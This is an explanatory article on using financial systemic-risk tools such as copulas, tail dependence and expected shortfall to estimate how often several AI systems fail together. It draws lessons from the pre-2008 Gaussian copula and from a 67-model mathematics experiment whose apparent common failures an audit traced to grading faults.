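# Using financial systemic-risk measures to quantify the joint failure of AI systems

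## Why error rates and average correlation do not give the chance of joint failure

Joint failure of AI systems means that several systems fail on the same input or at the same time. A company may put the same question to three language models and take the majority answer, use a second model to check the first, or keep a rival provider under contract as a backup. Each arrangement works only if some systems succeed where others fail. Engineers usually judge this from how often each system fails and how strongly the failures of any two systems are correlated. Neither measure gives the chance that all the systems fail at once, when a backup does not help. Banks face a similar problem, since many loans can go bad together and many banks can fail together, and over several decades they and their supervisors have developed measures for it.

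Shared models, training data and suppliers all make joint failure more likely. Many organisations build on the same few models, so a fault in one model affects every organisation that uses it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would make the same errors in hiring, lending and content moderation. Separate models can also fail together if their developers used similar data or architectures.

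Buying from different suppliers protects against joint failure less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or an architecture, but also when both are accurate, even if different developers built them. Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that an extra voter or reviewer adds only nominal redundancy if the models share the same weaknesses.

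In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. With twenty firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the chance of being passed over by all twenty would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because models can correctly agree that an applicant is a poor fit. The rest is why people worry about many employers relying on similar software.

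Joint failure matters most in rare conditions, because that is when people rely on a backup. Developers often plan to use several layers of safety techniques against dangerous AI behaviour, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose each of three techniques fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all three fail together in 10% of cases and the extra layers add nothing, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes.

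### Ten systems in two worlds

The error rate of a system is the share of inputs on which it fails. The pairwise error correlation measures how strongly the failures of two systems go together. For two systems with the same error rate p, it equals (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where q is the chance that both fail. It is 0 if the two fail independently and 1 if they always fail together, and people usually report its average over all pairs. The all-fail rate is the share of inputs on which every system in the group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a vote or router that always returns one of the systems' own answers must also fail on those inputs, so its error rate can't be lower than the all-fail rate.

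If ten AI systems each have an error rate of 5% and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given input is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

In world A there is a rare common shock, meaning a single event that makes every system fail at once. It occurs in 1% of conditions. In the other 99%, each system fails independently 4.04% of the time. (This is the model that Chen uses to study joint errors.) The figures follow in four steps:

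- Error rate: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05.
- Chance that two given systems both fail: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 0.0116.
- Pairwise correlation: (0.0116 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.19.
- All-fail rate: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404¹⁰, which is 1% to many decimal places.

World B has no common shock. Each condition has its own difficulty, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of failure for every system, and the systems fail independently once the difficulty is fixed. The difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. With a = 4/19 and b = 4, most conditions are very easy and a few are hard. Standard formulas for the beta distribution then give:

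- Error rate: a / (a + b) = 0.05.
- Pairwise correlation: 1 / (a + b + 1) = 0.19.
- All-fail rate: the average of the difficulty to the tenth power, which is a product of ten fractions, a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + 9)/(a + b + 9) = 0.000098, or about 0.01%.

The two worlds have the same error rates and correlations, but all ten systems fail together about a hundred times as often in world A.

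In both worlds, the first system fails 5% of the time, and the second fails 23% of the time when the first has failed. These rates are the same because the error rate and correlation determine how often two systems fail together, but not how often three do. When the first two have failed, the third fails 87% of the time in world A, where two failures are strong evidence of a common shock. In world B it fails 36% of the time, because two failures only suggest a fairly hard input.

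Correlation lowers the chance that at least one of the ten fails, from 40% under independence to 34% in world A and 24% in world B, because failures that cluster fall on fewer inputs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) works through the same contrast for two steps of an AI agent, each with a 5% failure rate. Compared with independence, the correlation measured there makes it 15% less likely that at least one step fails, but 6.7 times as likely that both fail. Whether correlation raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on whether one failure is enough to do the damage.

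The two worlds illustrate a general result, which Chen describes as classical. Error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the all-fail rate of three or more systems. Chen proves this with an example of three systems that each fail half the time. Every pair fails together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If exactly two systems fail in three quarters of cases and none fails in the rest, the all-fail rate is zero. If exactly one fails in three quarters of cases and all three fail in the rest, the all-fail rate is 25%. Full independence would give 12.5%.

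With three or more systems, error rates and pairwise figures give too few conditions to determine the chance of joint failure. Three systems can produce eight patterns of success and failure. The probabilities of these patterns must add up to one and match three error rates and three pairwise figures. These seven conditions leave one of the eight probabilities free. With ten systems, there are 1,024 patterns and only 56 conditions.

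For the ten systems above, the pairwise figures are consistent with any all-fail rate from zero to 1.16%. The upper limit is the chance that two given systems both fail, since all ten cannot fail together more often than two of them do. The lower limit applies if, for example, a random four of the ten fail together in 8.7% of conditions, a random one fails alone in 15.2%, and none fails in the rest. World A is close to the upper limit.

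Estimating an all-fail rate from pairwise data requires an assumption about the whole group. A common choice is a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. Copulas with the same correlation can differ greatly in their tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together.

One can instead count the inputs on which every system fails, but this takes more data than people tend to expect. In world A, a test of 100 inputs would contain no such event 37% of the time, and a test of 300 would contain none 5% of the time. In world B, it would take roughly 10,000 inputs to expect one such event. A bigger test does not help if it leaves out the rare condition. An average over ordinary inputs can also mislead because errors may be correlated differently in other cases. In committees of AI judges, the correlation between judges' errors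 can differ between good cases and bad ones, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The all-fail rate covers only the most extreme outcome. Banks more often want to know how large their losses could be, and they have two standard measures for this. Value-at-risk at 95% is the cut-off that the loss will stay at or below with 95% probability. Expected shortfall at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

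In the example of the ten systems, the loss is the number that fail. The table shows the expected counts over 10,000 conditions, rounded, with the two measures underneath.

| Systems that fail | Independent failures | World A (rare common shock) | World B (varying difficulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,987 | 6,554 | 7,565 |
| 1 | 3,151 | 2,760 | 1,225 |
| 2 | 746 | 523 | 556 |
| 3 | 105 | 59 | 298 |
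| 4 | 10 | 4 | 167 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 187 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| **95% value-at-risk** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **95% expected shortfall** | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| **99% expected shortfall** | 3.1 | 10 | 6.6 |

In world A, two or fewer systems fail in 9,837 of the 10,000 conditions, which is more than 95%, while one or fewer fail in only 9,314. The 95% value-at-risk is therefore 2. The expected shortfall is the average number of failures in the worst 500 conditions. Ten systems fail in 100 of these, four in 4, three in 59 and two in 337, which gives 1,867 failures and an average of 3.7.

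Value-at-risk is 2 both for independent systems and for systems that all collapse together once in a hundred conditions, because the common shock lies beyond the cut-off and the measure does not reflect how bad things get there. Expected shortfall rises from 2.3 to 3.7, but it is no substitute for the all-fail rate. At the 95% level, world B comes out worse than world A because its many clusters of three, four or five failures fill up the worst 5% of cases. The common shock dominates only at the 99% level. If total failure is the main concern, an analyst who picks the level without some idea of how often a common shock occurs can easily rank the two worlds in the wrong order. If the harm grows with each additional failure, the ranking at 95% may be appropriate.

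The *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) describes how the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, made the same change, replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall at 97.5%. The old measure ignored any loss with less than a 1% probability, which gave banks a reason to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but carried large losses in rare ones. At the 97.5% level, worlds A and B have almost the same expected shortfall, at 5.5 and 5.4.

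### Why bank supervisors came to care about joint failure

For a long time supervisors mostly asked whether each bank was sound on its own. In 2000 Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, told a conference of banking supervisors that this was not enough. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities and argues that supervisors can tolerate the occasional failure of one bank but should worry more about the correlated failure of many. Crockett also warned that steps that make sense for one bank can hurt the system, as when every bank tightens lending in a recession and so deepens it. The financial crisis of 2007–09 greatly strengthened this argument. Banks had taken credit for diversification based on correlations from before the crisis, and the Basel Committee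 found that those benefits disappeared when the crisis came. Its revised rules limit that credit by requiring a bank that uses its own model to average two figures, one that allows for diversification across types of risk and one that does not.

Supervisors also had to distinguish two ways many banks can fail together. In a common shock, one event, such as a deep recession, hits all of them directly. In contagion, one bank's failure causes another's, for instance when a bank cannot repay its loans and its lender fails as a result. The European Central Bank's *The concept of systemic risk* (2009) treats these as separate forms of systemic risk and adds a third, the slow build-up and sudden collapse of imbalances such as lending booms. It notes that the forms can combine, since banks weakened by a shock are more vulnerable to contagion. Crockett judged that costly episodes come from common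 exposures more often than from the knock-on effects of one failure.

The same distinction applies to AI. If a model provider goes offline and every product built on it stops, that is a common shock. If one agent passes a false result to a second, which acts on it and misleads a third, that is contagion, which Worlds A and B do not include. A second provider may help with the outage but does little about the false result, which requires checks between the agents. Neither the all-fail rate nor a correlation is enough to distinguish a common shock from contagion.

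*A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics* (2012), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, covers 31 systemic-risk measures. Financial measures relevant to joint failure fall into a few families. Value-at-risk and expected shortfall describe the size of extreme losses. One-factor models and copulas estimate how likely many borrowers are to default together. CoVaR and related measures estimate how much worse the outlook for the whole system becomes when one bank is in distress. Network models trace contagion through the debts that banks owe each other. Insurers have their own methods for adding up losses from a single event, such as a storm or software failure, that can affect all their customers.

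## The Gaussian copula and the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008

Before 2008, banks and credit-rating agencies had to estimate how often many loans would default together, but had few records of this happening. Most of them used a Gaussian copula, which describes the dependence between loans with the normal distribution. When American house prices fell and mortgage-backed securities collapsed, much of the public blame went to the formula. In *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* cover story, Salmon (2009) predicted that history would count the formula among the causes of the crisis.

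### Sklar's theorem

A copula separates how likely each event is from how the events go together. Take two losses, X and Y. Let F(x) be the chance that X is at most x, G(y) the chance that Y is at most y, and H(x, y) the chance that both are true at once. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that some function C always links the three:

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

C is the copula. The converse of the theorem also holds, so any copula combined with any two distributions gives a valid joint distribution (Hakwa, Jäger-Ambrożewicz and Rüdiger, 2012, *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR*). A bank can therefore estimate each borrower's chance of default separately, then choose the dependence between defaults.

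Suppose two borrowers each default with 5% probability. If they default independently, C(u, v) = uv and both default 0.25% of the time. If they always default together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, and both default 5% of the time. Under other copulas, the probability that both default can be anything from zero to 5%. Li (2000) notes in *On Default Correlation* that only one copula fits a given joint distribution if the separate distributions are continuous. This condition in the theorem matters for AI because a right-or-wrong answer is not continuous, whereas a sum of money is close enough.

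### A shared factor, private noise and a threshold

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, built the first such model in finance between 1987 and 1991, according to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, a history based partly on 114 interviews with people in the market. Vasicek worked for a firm that wanted banks to swap loans with one another, so it needed to know how a large pool of loans might behave. The one-factor version of the model gives each borrower i a score:

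Xᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

M is a random factor that all borrowers share, often interpreted as the state of the economy. Zᵢ is noise that affects only borrower i. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold c = Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the default probability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 2%, the threshold is −2.05. A higher ρ makes defaults cluster more strongly but leaves each borrower's default probability at p.

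Given M, the defaults are independent, each with probability Φ((c − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ)). With p = 2% and ρ = 0.3, this probability is 0.7% in an average economy (M = 0) and 13% at M = −2. M falls below −2 in about one period in 44.

In a very large pool of similar loans the private noise averages out, and the share of loans that default is simply this probability. Vasicek used this to derive the chance that the share L stays at or below any level x:

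P(L ≤ x) = Φ((√(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ)

The table applies the formula to loans that each default with 2% probability, so the expected share of defaults is 2% in every row.

| Correlation ρ | Fewer than 0.5% default | More than 10% default | More than half default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.4% | about 0% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 3.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
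| 0.99 | 96% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

As the correlation rises, good years and disastrous years both become more common. At 0.99 the whole pool behaves almost like a single loan.

### One correlation number for a whole pool

Vasicek's model covered one fixed period and did not show when within it a company would default. David Li, who had trained in actuarial science and statistics, borrowed a solution from insurance. Actuaries had used copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated a company's default like a death. He estimated the probability distribution of each company's time until default from the market prices of its debt, then joined these distributions with a copula. He showed that CreditMetrics, a widely used system from J.P. Morgan, already relied on a Gaussian copula without using the term, so he could use its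 correlations.

One of Li's examples is a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. With each company's default risk held fixed, the contract is worth 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they always default together. Li also wrote that separate distributions do not determine a unique joint distribution, and that the correlation in the copula differs from the correlation between the defaults themselves. For borrowers with a 5% default probability, a copula correlation of 0.48 gives a default correlation of only 0.19.

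The method was mainly used to price collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank put loans or bonds into a pool and sold claims on it in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche, the equity, absorbed the first losses, the middle or mezzanine tranches absorbed the next, and the senior tranches lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. The table above shows why correlation was so important. Low correlation makes the senior tranches very safe but almost guarantees some losses for the equity. High correlation makes the senior tranches riskier, but the equity often escapes with small losses.

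Banks that traded these products had to recalculate their hedges every day, and at one bank the simulations took more than forty hours. MacKenzie and Spears describe how modellers cut the time by assuming that all the dependence came from one shared factor. In 2003–04 banks launched standard CDO indices, each based on a fixed list of companies, such as 125 large North American ones. Their tranches had public prices, so a trader could assume the same correlation for every pair of companies and solve for the value at which the model matched a tranche's price. Traders used this value, called the implied correlation, in place of a statistical estimate that was hard to make.

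### The correlation smile

If the model were right, all tranches of an index would have the same implied correlation, because they depend on the same companies. But to match the prices, traders always needed a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the mezzanine ones, a pattern they called the correlation skew or smile. For some tranches two different correlations fitted the price equally well, and for others none did. J.P. Morgan's modellers introduced a method called base correlation that avoided most of these failures, but it still gave different correlations for different parts of the same pool.

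The smile is what one would expect if investors feared a general collapse more than a Gaussian copula with a single correlation allowed for. But prices also reflect other things. One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that investors would not do the legal work on a senior tranche for the 0.03% a year the model predicted, and wanted about 0.10%. The smile was therefore good evidence that a single correlation did not fit market prices, but weaker evidence about how often companies would default together.

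It also caused losses well before 2008. Some hedge funds had sold protection on equity tranches and bought it on mezzanine tranches. This hedged them against a general rise in credit risk, but not against a fall in correlation. In May 2005 Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk status, which raised the risk of a few companies defaulting while the rest stayed sound. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that the correlation smile steepened sharply as funds rushed to close the trade, and that on some days the standard model could not match market prices with any correlation.

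### The tail dependence coefficient

The tail dependence coefficient is a measure of how two losses behave in their extremes. One takes the chance that X is among its worst 1% of outcomes given that Y is among its own worst 1%, then repeats this for the worst 0.1%, the worst 0.01% and so on. The coefficient is the limit:

λ = lim P(X > F⁻¹(u) | Y > G⁻¹(u)) as u approaches 1

For quantities where low values are the bad ones, such as the scores in Vasicek's model, the same definition applies at the other end.

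For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever the correlation is below 1. Lecture slides from RiskLab at ETH Zurich credit this 1960 result to the statistician Masaaki Sibuya. If two scores have correlation ρ and the second is at −x, the first is normally distributed with mean −ρx and variance 1 − ρ². To reach −x as well, the first score must fall x · √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)) standard deviations below its mean. This distance grows without limit as x grows, so the probability that the first score also reaches −x tends to zero.

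The Student t copula changes this by multiplying every score by the same random scale. When the scale happens to be large, all the scores can become extreme together. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, build on this description of the t distribution as a mixture of Gaussians. An extreme value in one score now suggests that the scale is large, so the distance the other score must fall, measured in units of its own spread, settles at a fixed number. With ν degrees of freedom, where a lower ν means more extreme scales, the coefficient is

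λ = 2 · t₍ν₊₁₎(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

where t₍ν₊₁₎ is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4 the term in brackets is −1.29, the cumulative probability is 0.127, and λ is about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0, λ is 0.08.

The Clayton copula is C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ) for positive θ. It has tail dependence at the low end, with coefficient λ = 2^(−1/θ), and none at the high end, so it suits cases where extreme bad outcomes tend to occur together but extreme good ones do not.

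The next table compares the three copulas, with parameters (ρ = 0.5 for the Gaussian and the t, θ = 1 for the Clayton) that give each a Kendall's tau of one third. Kendall's tau measures how often two quantities rank cases in the same order.

| Threshold | Gaussian | Student t (ν = 4) | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 34% | 51% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 50% |
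| Worst 0.01% | 2% | 26% | 50% |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Each entry is the chance that one variable is beyond the threshold if the other is. Under the Gaussian copula, this chance falls to zero slowly. At the 5% threshold it is still 24%, almost five times what independence would give, so joint failures need not be rare at ordinary thresholds even when the coefficient is zero. But a coefficient of zero means that the Gaussian copula understates joint failures more and more as events get rarer.

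The three models differ in the same way on real data. Staudt's *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas* (2010) fitted all three copulas to the daily stock returns of two large reinsurers from 1996 to 2008. Kendall's tau was 0.25 for all three, but the tail-dependence coefficient for joint falls was 0 for the Gaussian, 0.17 for the t and 0.35 for the Clayton.

The ten AI systems described earlier show how large the error from using a Gaussian model can be. A Gaussian one-factor model with a score correlation of 0.48 matches the error rate and correlation of worlds A and B, but it gives an all-fail rate of about 0.026%. The true rate in world A, which has a common shock, is about forty times higher. Adding systems widens the gap. In the Gaussian model, each system's chance of failure stays below 100% however bad the shared factor is, so each extra system lowers the all-fail rate, but in world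 A that rate never drops below 1%.

The Marshall–Olkin copula, which comes from reliability engineering, includes the common shock, so it gives a positive probability to two components failing at exactly the same moment. Calabrese and Osmetti (2014), in *Modelling cross-border systemic risk in the European banking sector*, applied it to bank failures in Italy, Germany and the UK between 1995 and 2012 and found that it fitted better than the Gaussian and the other copulas they tried.

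### The warning about correlation

Statisticians had warned about this before Li's paper came out. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) argued that correlation is a natural measure for normal distributions and the wider elliptical family, in which points of equal probability density form ellipses, but can be badly misleading outside that family. When variables are jointly normal, their individual distributions and correlations determine their joint distribution, and risk managers had come to assume that this was true in general. The paper also used counterexamples to show that some common beliefs about correlation are false. Its authors repeated the warning for practitioners in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, published in the trade magazine *Risk*.

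Outliers can make correlation misleading. In an example from Staudt, a single outlying point lowers the ordinary correlation of two closely related variables to 0.00, while Kendall's tau stays at 0.92. A rank measure such as Kendall's tau handles outliers, but it does not determine how variables behave together in the tail. The three copulas in the table above have the same tau and still differ completely there.

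### What happened in 2007–08, and what was to blame

The worst losses came from CDOs whose pools contained slices of other securities. Banks turned subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, into securities divided into tranches. They then put the mezzanine tranches, often rated BBB, into new CDOs, and rating agencies rated much of the result AAA, their highest rating. The agencies' CDO teams treated these pools almost like pools of company debt. When Standard & Poor's introduced its Gaussian model in 2001, it used a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. It had little data to check this against, because default records for subprime mortgages began only in the 1990s and covered almost continuous growth in house prices and one mild recession.

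House prices then fell, and securities that the models had treated as only moderately related defaulted together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

Those who blame the formula can point to its zero tail dependence, the correlation smile and its reliance on one number that was hard to estimate. During the crisis, the price of protection on senior index tranches rose so high that for long periods no correlation in the standard model could match it. Salmon writes that people largely ignored warnings about the formula's limits because it was making them so much money.

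In eight interviews that MacKenzie and Spears held with modellers before the crisis, five modellers gave a view of the Gaussian copula, and all five criticised it. One called it an elaborate interpolation rather than a model. They kept using it because auditors and risk managers accepted it as the market standard. That acceptance let a trader book the expected profit on a ten-year deal on the first day and collect a bonus on it. A bank with a better model might also have lost money for years, because everyone else's prices would still have followed the old one.

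The same research suggests that Li's formula played a smaller part in the mortgage losses than its reputation implies. The trading desks that used it on company debt had losses of around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The losses that could destroy a bank came from mortgage CDOs, which the agencies usually rated with older one-period models. Banks also deliberately exploited those ratings. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had run optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn a large enough AAA tranche, which in practice meant searching for risks that the rating model missed.

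Vasicek's model shows roughly how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose a senior tranche loses money once more than 20% of the loans in a large pool default.

| Model | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, default probability 2%, correlation 0.3 | 0.7% |
| Same, but a Student t copula with 4 degrees of freedom | 2.4% |
| Same as the first row, but correlation 0.6 | 2.5% |
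| Same as the first row, but default probability 10% | 15% |

The size of each change is arbitrary, so the table can't show which mistake did the most harm in 2007. It does show that replacing the Gaussian copula would not have corrected a rating based on a default probability that was much too low. On the evidence, the main faults in the mortgage CDOs were the inputs and the incentives to exploit them. The formula was also partly to blame, because it made ratings depend heavily on a correlation that nobody could check. Staudt similarly blames the assumptions people made when using these models rather than the mathematics.

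After the crisis, modellers kept the Gaussian copula for CDOs but adjusted it by letting the amount that creditors recover fall in bad times. Of the banks that used copulas to model operational risk, the risk of losses from things like fraud or system failures, 83% used a Gaussian one, according to a Basel Committee paper cited in the blog post *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well*. *Principal Component Copulas for Capital Modeling and Systemic Risk* (Gubbels, Ypma and Oosterlee, 2023) reports that the Student t copula and its extensions have become popular for market data because they allow for tail dependence. Standard risk models can still underestimate joint crashes. For the thirteen largest cryptocurrencies, they put the probability of a market-wide crash about eight times too low, according to *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (Mallela and Leonelli, 2026).

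### What "tail" can mean for AI systems

In finance, the tail usually means large losses. For AI systems it can mean at least three things, and a system that does well on one may do badly on another.

Suppose several AI agents manage purchases for a company, and the severity of each agent's failures ranges from a few dollars lost to millions. These losses are close to continuous, so the tail dependence coefficient applies to them as it does to stock returns. It is hard, however, to collect enough very large losses to estimate the coefficient.

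The loss can also mean the number of systems that fail, as it did in worlds A and B. In a one-factor model, the expected shortfall per system approaches a limit as the group grows, because only the shared factor still matters.

It can also mean that the condition is rare, as with an unusual file format or a language few users write in. Each failure may be mild, and the systems may be reliable everywhere else. The relevant measure is the failure rate within that condition, so testers have to find or create such inputs.

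The number of systems that fail does not always indicate how severe the harm is. An outage at a model provider may stop hundreds of products for ten minutes and do little harm to each, while a single agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records does severe damage.

Most tests of AI systems record only whether an answer is right or wrong. Because every wrong answer counts the same, the data can't show whether an answer was among the worst 0.1%, so they have no tail in the sense of the coefficient. For two systems, the data give one relevant figure, the chance that one fails when the other has failed. This was 23% in worlds A and B, and it can't be recalculated at a stricter threshold.

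The choice of copula still affects the estimates. Staudt compares two reinsurers that each default with 3% probability, again with a Kendall's tau of 0.25. The Gaussian copula gives a 0.4% chance that both default, while three copulas with strong tail dependence give 1.0%. This difference arises at the 3% threshold itself, not in the limit. If each copula is instead set to match an observed rate of joint default, they all give the same probability that both reinsurers default and can differ only for groups of three or more.

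Researchers can get around the problem by assuming a hidden score behind each answer, as Vasicek did for borrowers, and some have fitted copulas to language models this way. They can use right-or-wrong data to measure how often two, three or all of the systems fail together, and a good model should reproduce those rates. But the data don't reveal how the hidden scores behave beyond the failure threshold, so any tail dependence coefficient calculated this way depends on the copula the researcher chose.

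## Sixty-seven language models answering the same mathematics problems

In June 2026 Chen tried to measure an all-fail rate on real AI systems by giving the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. Chen reported that all 67 models failed on 17 of the problems. Copulas fitted to the same results predicted fewer than half as many joint failures. The data looked like world A, where a rare common shock makes every system fail at once.

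The finding did not hold up. In September Chen updated the study's project page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), with an audit that traced all 17 cases to faults in the test. Sixteen came from defective grading and one from an answer that had been cut short, so the corrected count is 0 of 330. The study's methods are still useful, and the grading errors matter to anyone who measures joint failure because they produced the same statistical pattern as a common shock.

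### The June experiment

The problems came from MATH-500, a standard set of free-response competition questions. Chen reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers. The pool ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models that cost a few cents per million tokens. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer, and Chen kept only the 330 problems that every model had answered. Every model got the same 17 problems wrong, an all-fail rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

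Chen then made predictions from only the error rates and the pairwise figures, using three copula models. The simplest was the one-factor Gaussian copula that banks used for loans, with one correlation for all the language models. A second version gave each of the 2,211 pairs its own correlation. These correlations were estimated one pair at a time and contradicted each other, so Chen replaced them with the nearest consistent set, which lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74. The third model was a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence. Its coefficient was 0.69.

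| Model fitted to the June data | Predicted all-fail rate | Observed rate (5.2%) divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One-factor Gaussian, plain correlation of 0.53 | 0.16% | 32 |
| One-factor Gaussian, tetrachoric correlation of 0.78 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Gaussian with a correlation for every pair | 2.3% | 2.25 |
| Clayton | 2.6% | 2.0 |

Chen ran similar tests in other subjects. Of 63 hard programming problems, there were 5 that none of the 18 models tested solved. Each of 130 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the options from the science questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. Of the 79 questions with a full set of graded answers, there were 10 that all 18 models got wrong. Chen concluded that joint failure depends more on the task's format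 than on its subject, and that it appears when models must produce an answer themselves.

### Plain and tetrachoric correlation

The first two rows of the table use the same copula and the same data, but their predictions differ thirteenfold because they use different definitions of "correlation".

The plain correlation treats a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, and correlates those numbers. A Gaussian copula, however, needs the correlation between the hidden scores that it assumes behind the answers. The statistician Karl Pearson worked out how to estimate this in 1900, and the result is called the tetrachoric correlation. For two systems, the calculation has three steps:

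- Turn each system's error rate into a threshold on a normal distribution, so that the score falls below the threshold as often as the system fails.
- Count how often both systems fail on the same question.
- Find the correlation between the two normal scores at which both fall below their thresholds exactly that often.

In worlds A and B, the plain correlation is 0.19 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.48. With a correlation of 0.48, the one-factor model gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance that ten systems all fail, compared with about 1 in 2 million with a correlation of 0.19.

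The plain correlation is even less suitable when models differ in quality. Suppose one model fails on 5% of questions and another on 25%, and the weaker model fails wherever the stronger one does. Their failures are as closely linked as those rates allow, and the tetrachoric correlation is 1. The plain correlation is only 0.40, because the weaker model also fails on many questions that the stronger one gets right. Chen's pool included some of the strongest models and some of the smallest, so this effect was probably large.

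Chen admits that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake and produced a 32-fold gap. Anyone who puts an average error correlation from a published table into a copula formula will make the same mistake.

Like other copulas set to match a pair's joint failures, the tetrachoric correlation reproduces them exactly, so data on pairs cannot be used to test its assumption that scores are normal. Richer data help a little. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both whether a model was right and the probability it gave to the correct option, and puts them on one scale of hidden correlation, but it has to assume that both kinds of data share the same correlation.

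### Why a common shock widens the gap in larger groups

Chen also drew random subsets of the 67 models and repeated the comparison for each subset size. With two models, the observed and predicted rates were equal, which the fitting guarantees. Their ratio then rose steadily with subset size and reached 2.5 with all 67 models.

A common shock would do this. As in world A, the all-fail rate can't drop below the probability of the shock, while the rate in the one-factor Gaussian model falls towards zero as systems are added. Chen proves that the ratio of the first rate to the second therefore grows without limit. In world A it rises from about 40 for ten systems to more than 2,000 for sixty-seven.

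It is tempting to put this down to the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence, and one passage of the June paper does say that any positive tail dependence forces the gap to widen. Chen goes on to reject that explanation, for good reason. Under a Clayton copula, m models that each fail with probability u all fail together with probability

(m · u^−θ − m + 1)^(−1/θ)

This also falls slowly to zero as m grows. Tail dependence describes how two systems behave in the extreme and, unlike a common shock, doesn't prevent other systems from succeeding.

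Chen checked this in a simulation that fitted the one-factor model to data from each kind of dependence. With Clayton data and a tail dependence coefficient of 0.71, the model understated the all-fail rate 4-fold for 53 systems. Raising the coefficient to 0.84 reduced the understatement to 2.6-fold, because stronger tail dependence also raises the pairwise correlation, which the one-factor model captures. With a common shock in 5% of cases, the model understated the rate more than ten-million-fold. The simulation seems to have used the plain correlation, which exaggerates all these figures, so the contrast between them is more informative than their size.

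By this reasoning, a gap points to a common shock if it widens with the size of the group and a Clayton copula cannot account for it. The June data showed both features. The reasoning is sound, but it can't identify what the shock is.

### What the audit found

In the mathematics test, the shock came from the grader. *CO · FAILURE* gives examples of reference answers, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", that no model's response could match. The grader marked all 67 models wrong on these questions, however well they answered.

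| Test | All models failed, June | All models failed, after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| A harder set of mathematics problems | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

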